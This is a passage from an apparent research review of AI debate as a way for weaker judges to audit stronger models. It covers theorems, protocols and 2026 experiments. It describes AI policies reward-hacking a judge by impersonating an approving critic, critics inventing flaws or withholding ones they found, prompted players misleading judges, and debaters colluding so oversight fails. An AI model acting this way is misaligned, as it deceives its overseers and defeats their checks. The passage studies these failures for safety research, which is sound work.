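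Consultancy, in which the policy defends its answer, could mislead the judge. The Opus judge endorsed a wrong answer in 16.0% of cases when it saw only the answer, and in 27.7% when it also saw the policy's defence. The defence also made the judge much better at recognising correct answers. An auditor who asks a model to explain its own work should expect both effects.

Even with these gains, an auditor would miss many errors. About 40% of the Opus policy's answers were wrong, and after debate the judge endorsed nearly half of those. Critics' approvals were also unreliable, since 9% to 26% of the answers they approved were wrong, depending on the pairing. Their objections were right 67% to 97% of the time.

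Critics invented flaws in correct answers in less than 2% of cases on ARC and in 3.0% to 10.7% of cases on code. The judges read the programs but did not run them, so a plausible account of a program's behaviour could mislead them. In one debate, as the researchers describe it, the critic stepped through a correct program by hand, left out a line that lowers a counter, and reported a failure that never happens. It repeated the mistake after the policy pointed out the missing line, though running the program would have shown that the critic was wrong.

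The speeches after the critic's opening added nothing measurable. On the three pairings where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges read the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening. With the largest Qwen model, leaving out the later speeches cut the estimated cost per answer from about 6 cents to 2 cents. The speeches may still be useful in training, which the experiment did not cover. They might also matter more in an audit if the policy were lying, since the policies tested here made only honest mistakes.

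### Why only some judges benefited

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

How much a critic can help depends partly on how it compares with the judge. The Opus and gpt-oss critics caught almost the same share of wrong answers, 49% and 47%. But when the judges saw only the answers, the Opus judge was wrong 37.0% of the time and the gpt-oss judge 16.7%, so the Opus judge had much more to gain. Across all the puzzles, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was about equal to its judge. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at solving puzzles, so this alone did not predict where debate would help.

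A further test supports this explanation. The researchers kept the debates of the largest Qwen model but replaced the judge with a copy of that model. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 69% to about 81%, while its score after debate stayed near 84%. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge needed the critic less, not because the critic was any worse.

The two judges that didn't benefit also checked less once a critic was involved. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy and only 31% after debate. It often repeated what the policy or critic had said as though that were verification. Another AI model classified the sampled transcripts behind these percentages, and no person had checked its classifications, but a drop this large is unlikely to be just noise.

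The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two conditions from that of general ability. The researchers recommend first testing a critic on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, to see whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

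### What the critics had no reason to hide

In the real debate about the tree puzzle, the critic approved the faulty program. While preparing its first speech, it worked out that n = 2 and s = 2 was an impossible request and that the program would probably accept it. But its instructions were to defend the position it had already taken, so it wrote that the program was correct. The judge still rejected the program after testing n = 3 and s = 3, which it chose itself. The policy's next speech dismissed inputs such as "2 2", so the critic's reasoning seems to have reached the other participants, and that reasoning may have helped the judge.

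Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with the objection in their summary of this debate, but their full transcript contradicts this. They also print a successful ARC debate in full, and there too the critic approved a wrong answer. It had found it suspicious that the policy's grid contained two copies of the original, but dropped the point because it could not work out the correct grid. The judge then found that none of the worked examples contained two copies. So the evidence that judges learned from critics' objections has to come from the overall scores, not from these two debates.

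An instruction to be consistent was enough to make the tree critic withhold a flaw it had found. None of the experiments described here used critics selected or trained to have hidden goals. Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues did use deliberately planted flaws, which were harder to find but gave the critics no motive to conceal them. The critics in the 2026 debates reviewed ordinary mistakes and were told they would win by assessing the answer correctly. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about f, the chance of finding a flaw, and about how well judges confirm one, but very little about r for a critic that wants the flaw to go unnoticed. To study that, researchers have had to build critics that withhold flaws.

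## What debate theory guarantees and what it assumes

One failing input can show that a program is wrong, but showing that a large piece of work is right may take thousands of steps, and a judge has time to check only a few. In a debate with the right rules, two AI players can lead the judge to a step that settles the question. An auditor can rely on a theorem about these rules only if the players and the judge in the audit meet its conditions.

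### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose a model claims that there are seven prime numbers between 1 and 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. A judge could find the mistake by testing all sixteen numbers, but Irving and colleagues use a similar counting problem to show that a debate can reduce this to a single test. The defender states how many primes lie in each half of the range. The accuser picks the half whose count it disputes, and the defender splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. They repeat this until one number remains for the judge to test.

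| Range in dispute | Defender's count | How the defender splits it | Accuser disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against the defender. Besides this test, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the previous count. The possible choices form a tree that ends in sixteen numbers, and the debate follows one path through it. Doubling the range adds one step, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about thirty steps.

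The path is informative only because the accuser picked it well. In each row, only one half of the defender's answer is wrong, so an accuser that picked halves at random would reach the false claim about 15 one time in sixteen. A defender that correctly says six can tell the truth at every step, so the accuser can't win, whichever halves it picks.

### Players with unlimited computation

Theorists describe a judge's limits by how the number of steps it takes grows with the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge never takes more steps than some fixed power of that length. Alone, it can solve the class of problems called P, and if someone supplies a proof, it can also confirm "yes" answers to problems in the class NP.

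Irving and colleagues proved that debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes belongs to this class, because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and remember only the running total. For each problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the correct answer. The defender of a claim q can win exactly when

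∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The defender can make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the accuser replies (x₁), the defender can answer with a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano later added cross-examination, in which the judge and players can question separate copies of each debater. The copies cannot communicate, so a lying debater has trouble changing its story to suit the next question. A language model can be cross-examined by asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states that cross-examination extends debate to all of NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, though these proofs may be far too long for anyone to read.

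Both results assume that the players have unlimited computation and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The guarantees may therefore not hold for players that try hard but play imperfectly. Irving and colleagues add that the players need similar abilities, since a much stronger player might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

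### Doubly-efficient debate

A real model cannot do unlimited work to refute a lie, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for debate rules under which the honest player needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computation. They treat human judgement as a black box that the players and judge can consult but not inspect. The players predict what a person would say, and the judge asks actual people.

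In the simplest version with cross-examination, the defender writes out its whole argument, the accuser names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest player's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is.

Another version of debate allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the accuser disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This protocol gives the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and repeating it makes it more accurate.

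The number of ratings depends on how sensitive the final answer is to human judgement. If a change of at most ε in the raters' probabilities can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, the number of ratings grows with K². It does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. For K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

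The theorem uses people's judgements to define what counts as correct, so it does not cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some kinds of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that problem open. The theorem also requires the honest defender to write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check from start to finish. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument may be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is quite short.

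### Obfuscated arguments

The defender can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts, as in the prime-counting debate, and expanding only the part in dispute. But an honest accuser may then not know which part is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. The defender claims that the number is itself prime. The accuser can tell that this is false by running a fast test. The defender then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the accuser would have to factor the number to identify which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The defender can make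 these claims without knowing the factors either.

A judge may find it hard to distinguish an obfuscated argument from a long honest one, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random finds the error 0.1% of the time. In a code audit, an accuser might recognise from long experience that a change is probably faulty without being able to say where. Obfuscation arose in earlier experiments without being planned, which suggests that debaters can stumble on it without special knowledge of cryptography.

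### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper's remedy, prover-estimator debate, replaces the accuser with an estimator, which only has to give reasonable probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. The prover then splits the claim into subclaims, the estimator gives a probability for each, and the prover chooses one to examine next. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

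The prover gains points by predicting inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. If the estimator gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, a prover that predicted the 30% was too low gains 0.5 points on average, and the estimator loses the same amount. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses once the estimator's probabilities conflict with each other or with the human judge.

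Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for the main claim to hold, and neither player can tell which one is false. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. This agrees with its view that the main claim is false, so the prover has no inconsistency to exploit. If the prover then examines a subclaim, it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator's 90% is off by only 0.1.

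The estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument, so an honest prover needs an argument that tolerates some doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one mistake would overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

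A correct argument can lose if it is too unstable. Mathematical proofs are a typical example because every step has to hold. One proposed remedy is to require computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate.

The theorem shows that in a debate of d rounds, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does, if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim it raises. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average score to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover facing such an estimator therefore scores highest by answering correctly. The researchers conclude that if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, then at equilibrium the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that depends on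 how reliably the conditions hold.

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion when q is 10, so the result suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that three of the researchers found and corrected.

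The guarantee also holds only on average. If ε is 0.1%, the prover could still be wrong about nearly 50 of 10,000 code changes, and those could be the ones that matter most.

### The October 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a protocol for the same stable arguments, and the protocol works on each individual question. Its rules are as follows.

1. The defender states its answer.
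2. The defender splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. It loses immediately if these answers do not imply its claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand.
3. The accuser calculates ρ for this argument, and the defender loses if ρ exceeds an agreed limit.
4. The accuser picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to subclaims that matter more to the conclusion. This becomes the current claim.
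5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 for d levels, and the judge decides whether the defender's last answer is correct.

In the example with 66 supporting studies, the accuser picks one of the 66 at random. If the defender's conclusion is false, at least 17 of them do not really support it, so the accuser picks one of those at least 26% of the time.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. If a claim is false, correcting all the defender's wrong answers to its subclaims would reverse the conclusion. The accuser calculates its probabilities so that any group of subclaims whose correction would reverse the conclusion has a total probability of at least 1/ρ. A false claim therefore leads to a false subclaim at the next level with at least that probability. After d levels, a defender that started with a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever its strategy. An honest defender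 that has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims always wins.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer, and 293 runs together have at least a 99% chance. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 final judgements.

The calculation assumes that the judge never rules against a true final claim. If the judge did so 1% of the time, independently in each run, an honest defender would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95% of the time. The theorem allows auditors to reject work after one lost run, but they could not do that with such a judge.

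The protocol removes two limitations of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee no longer depends on an average over many questions, and the accuser no longer needs a strategy suited to its opponent. Honest play is the best strategy for each player whatever the other does. The accuser needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. If every step of an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ, the accuser and judge together need at least 0.98ρᵈ judgements to be right 99% of the time. This total includes the accuser's predictions of what a person would say.

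That limit is a serious problem for code audits, because one bad line can make a change unsafe. If the defender splits "this change is safe" into ten parts that must all be safe, ρ is 10. After three levels of such splits, ρᵈ is 1,000, which is also the number of final claims in the tree, so picking claims at random saves no work compared with checking them all. An accuser that could locate the vulnerability could point to it directly, but the auditors would then depend on the accuser to report it.

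### Which theorems apply to an audit

In the earlier example, a company audits a change to its login service without knowing either debater's goals. The table shows what each theorem guarantees in this case, assuming the judge gets the final step right.

| Protocol | Both try to win | One is honest, the other is not | Neither tries to expose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Right verdict if play is perfect | Honest player wins if it has unlimited computation | No guarantee |
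| Doubly-efficient debate | Right verdict if both play well enough | Honest player usually wins if the full argument can be written out | No guarantee |
| Prover-estimator debate | Prover is right on almost all questions at equilibrium | Honest prover scores well with a stable argument; a suitable estimator limits a dishonest prover on average | No guarantee |
| October 2026 protocol | Right verdict over enough runs, for stable arguments | Same | Same, if software replaces the accuser |

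The results about perfect play and equilibrium concern contests in which both players try to win. But a model can try to win and still miss the best argument. If the accuser overlooks the missing session check, its play is not perfect and the original theorem does not apply. The October protocol requires less skill from the accuser, which only has to do a calculation and make a random choice.

The theorems are most useful when one player is honest, because several of them hold whatever the other player does. If the policy has hidden a vulnerability, an honest accuser can expose it in a doubly-efficient debate even if the policy is far more capable. If the policy is honest and the accuser is malicious, the judge still accepts the good change. The auditors do not need to know in advance which player is honest, since the judge checks the disputed step either way. This is a good argument for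 using a trusted model as the accuser, but that model must be able to follow the whole written argument and predict human judgement on every step.

If neither player tries to expose the other, the judge can check a true statement and still reach the wrong verdict. In the prime-counting debate, the accuser could dispute the correct count for 1 to 8. The defender would then answer truthfully to the end, and the judge would uphold the false claim that there are seven primes.

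Doubly-efficient debate has the same weakness. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without human feedback and trust the defender's output unless the accuser objects, so sabotage would get through whenever the accuser stayed silent. The scores in prover-estimator debate would not reveal the problem either. If the estimator endorses a false claim and the prover calls every estimate about right, the prover can get the same score as an honest prover.

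The October protocol is a partial exception, because ordinary software can do the accuser's work, at least for simple rules such as a majority vote. The defender then has no second model to collude with, and the guarantee holds whatever the defender's goals are. Someone still has to check that the subclaims settle the main claim. A defender might propose that the login change is safe if most of its tests pass. That argument could be very stable, but a single failed test might reveal a flaw that lets an attacker in.

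### Questioning a single model

The second debater may be unnecessary if software can choose what to examine. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a 2026 result by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi in which a single model proves its work to an efficient judge. One version applies when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, considers a fallible person questioning one model. This resembles consultancy, but the person accepts a claim because it has passed enough checks, not because the model argued well. In the paper's example, a model claims that its proposed conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, the organiser draws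 a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

If a schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, a requirement drawn at random is a broken one with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a bad schedule passes a round with probability at most 1 − c/J. The organiser starts with a score of 1, divides it by 1 − c/J after each pass, and accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever accepting a bad schedule is then at most δ, regardless of the model's answers or goals.

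This protection can require many checks. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes were independent. A good schedule also has to pass all 332 checks. Even if the model always answers adequately, the theorem's lower bound on the chance of accepting a good schedule is 0.9³³², which is practically zero. The real chance could be much higher, since a good schedule may still pass a careless check.

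Random checks work better when each one tests the whole claim. To check the product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. In the paper's worked example, a person who runs five such checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with at most 6.2% for a person who redoes the whole multiplication once. Both bounds assume rates of human error that nobody has measured for this task.

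Free questioning has no such guarantee. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the questioner was a smaller model, though the difference could be chance. In a separate test on harder exam questions, Sonnet tried to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones.

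Questioning one model with fixed checks appeals to an auditor mainly because the result does not depend on an accuser's honesty. However, it is hard to find checks that would expose any serious flaw. The guarantees do not cover tasks that concern a program's behaviour on every possible input, and the safety of a login service depends largely on such behaviour. The company could check that the new code rejects a list of expired sessions, but a vulnerability that nobody thought to test for would remain.

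## Experiments on debate with weak judges and misaligned players

The theorems describe players that argue as well as the rules allow, but training may not produce such players. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to win debates before a weaker AI judge and recorded what it learned. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the reward comes from an AI judge's verdicts. The Google DeepMind team included Shah, who had said in early 2025 that debate did not work yet.

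Most earlier experiments tested whether debate helps a judge but did not train the debaters. Many used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. As Kenton and colleagues recount, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges in 2022. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the text, while an earlier team led by Kenton had mixed results when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained debaters on hidden stories. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became more accurate as those debaters got stronger. But a debater can help with a hidden story just by quoting from it, whereas someone auditing a code change can usually read all of the code and needs help understanding it.

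### Training two players against a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each problem has a definite answer, so the researchers could measure how often the policy was right and how often the judge was fooled. They did not use the answers in debate training, because developers would not have answers for the tasks where they most need debate.

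The policy was a model roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

In each debate, the policy wrote a solution, and then the same model, with a different prompt, acted as the critic and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was one minus that share, so if six of the eight votes favoured the policy, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used both rewards to update the same weights. For comparison, they also trained a policy without a critic, whose solutions went straight to the judge.

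### Accuracy and the judge's verdicts

Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy, after an early peak, fell. The researchers tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

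Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 650 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.74. If the policy becomes more persuasive but no better at mathematics, the judge might accept 690 right answers and 240 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.71 to 0.93, while the MCC would fall to 0.33.

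In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top. At lunch, a colleague hears that letter 8 is done. The task was to count the possible orders for typing the rest. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always came next. The secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might bring it later, so the right answer is 704. The policy's solution also included remarks in the critic's name approving each step, although no critic took part. It described how the judge would follow the argument, and the judge accepted the answer. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations. The judge's explanations also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500.

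With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy did not learn to impersonate anyone. At its best, the policy trained by debate solved 74.7% of held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the policy trained without a critic. A policy rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

A gain of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

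Stable verdicts matter to auditors too, because a company may audit a model with the same judge it used in training. Any trick that worked on the judge in training would probably work again in the audit. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this. Policies trained with an AI judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones, while the policy trained from the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems. The researchers suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

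Changing the judge may not be enough to catch a model that has learned to mislead its original judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to mislead the AI judges they trained with. The policies' outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark with a different AI judge.

### What the critic learned

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's arguments to get these results. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. The limits also have a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

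Even with a limit, the critic learned both good and bad habits. In one debate, the policy calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that the variables could never produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge confirmed it. In another debate, the policy correctly found both solutions of an equation, but the critic called its reasoning contradictory. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

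The critic was usually prompted to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. Prompting it instead to make the strongest possible case against the solution led to the same behaviour. An auditor using this critic would learn little from the fact that it objected, since it objected to nearly everything.

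The risk was greater with a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and was told to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic then often invented quotations from the policy's solution or falsely accused it of misreading the question, and easily swayed the judge. When the policy could reply to the critique, its accuracy rose nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. But the policy also began to use capital letters and accuse the critic in these replies, so the judge's improvement did not come from especially honest debates.

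In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic on solutions from a fixed model. When they rewarded it for telling right answers from wrong ones, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too erratic or too stubborn. In an audit, a critic may therefore recognise a wrong answer and try to expose it but fail to convince the judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise concluded that a critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors and that the judge must check the critic's claims.

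The researchers also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, so the players had probably stopped improving, but this does not show they had reached the equilibrium described in the theorems.

### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could correct players that started out trying to deceive the judge. They prompted the policy to solve each problem privately and then present a convincing solution with a subtle mistake that changed the final answer. In some runs, they also prompted the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. The judge received its normal instructions.

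At first the players mostly did as the prompts asked, though not very skilfully. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n for which n, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The policy tried five cases, found that none worked, and then answered 1024 without explanation. The right answer is 4096. The judge, which had no critic, miscalculated the eighth root of 1024 and stated that 1024 was the known answer. It eventually found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejected the solution.

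In other solutions, the policy gave itself away, for example by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. When told to mislead, the critic made vague complaints about the wording of problems. It often missed the policy's obvious errors or accepted plainly faulty mathematics.

During training, the policy came to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary runs. With the normal judge, debate again kept the verdicts more reliable than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. In the run with a weakened judge and no critic, the policy stopped following the prompt after about a fifth of the training, and later learned to exploit the judge.

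When the researchers weakened the judge and told both players to mislead, the policy's peak accuracy still roughly matched that of ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors or the judge from believing them. Developers who only want a more accurate policy might accept this, because they can discard the debates after training. But an auditor needs reliable verdicts, because the company uses them to decide whether to accept the work.

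The better results also don't show how a model with goals of its own would behave in an audit. The policy stopped following the prompt because training repeatedly updated its weights to reward this change, and an audit doesn't update the weights. The prompt also conflicted with the reward from the start, since it called for wrong answers and the judge usually rewarded right ones. A scheming policy would have avoided this conflict by solving the problems correctly.

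The players' behaviour before training is a closer comparison to that of an audited model. They had a reason to mislead the judge, and training had not yet taught them to ignore that reason. The policy gave wrong answers and the critic let obvious errors pass. An auditor should expect similar behaviour from a model that already wants to deceive and whose weights will not change.

This comparison is imperfect. The prompted players were clumsy, and a scheming model might hide its intentions much better. They were also explicitly instructed to deceive, whereas a deployed model with unknown goals may not be trying to deceive anyone. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave tests on learned misaligned behaviour to future work.

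### Experiments with less encouraging critics

Another team trained debaters on mathematics in 2026, and its critic did more damage. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, became more accurate during training. But the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the policy at first, then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the policy could no longer reply.

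Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems in that experiment, and they believe this led the other team to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning. The debates also had no comparable restriction to keep the critic from overwhelming the judge. The policy got better at mathematics in both experiments, so its improvement is poor evidence that the judge's verdicts are sound.

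In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, used a cheaper substitute for training. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They could imitate training by drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rated highest, a method called best-of-n. Drawing more solutions tests the judge harder, because the draw is more likely to include a wrong but persuasive one. The researchers could imitate training the critic in the same way, by keeping the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution.

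The experiment covered 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, the solutions the judge liked best were more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on average, although the test could have missed a small effect.

This seems to conflict with a preliminary finding by Kenton and colleagues that fixed critics did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the policy. Best-of-n applies much less pressure than a long training run, which gives a policy time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia's researchers also say that a stronger critic might help under greater pressure. Their result is mildly encouraging for audits, where the critic is also fixed. But Arcadia's critics were told to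 attack every solution and had no reason to spare a bad one.

One of the programming problems shows how a critique can succeed for the wrong reason. A walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random until it has visited every point. A program used an incorrect formula for the expected number of moves. With two arms of length 1, the correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. A weak critique tested this case and gave the answer as 6, which matched the formula. The strongest critique tested the same case but gave the answer as 4 and noted that the formula gave 6. Based on this false calculation, the judge gave the program no chance of being right.

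### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared how people and AI models judge the same debates. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no special training for the task.

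The experiment tested whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief, so about half of the 507 human participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Some participants chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Instead of reading a debate, others questioned a single AI consultant, which defended one of the statements whether or not it was true.

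Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but that group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give. The group had only about 90 people, so its final score is not clearly better than guessing, and an auditor would need a far more reliable judge.

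People's confidence after reading a debate helped predict whether they judged the debated statement correctly. Accuracy was 61.3% overall, including people who later discussed the statements in groups, and 75.0% among the 28% who were at least 85% confident. Auditors could accept confident verdicts sooner and investigate the rest, though a persuasive liar might also make a judge confident.

Carro and colleagues tested some AI judges without special instructions. In other runs, a prompt gave the judge either a true or a false belief about the topic, to imitate the human participants. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after debate.

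| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among models without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly.

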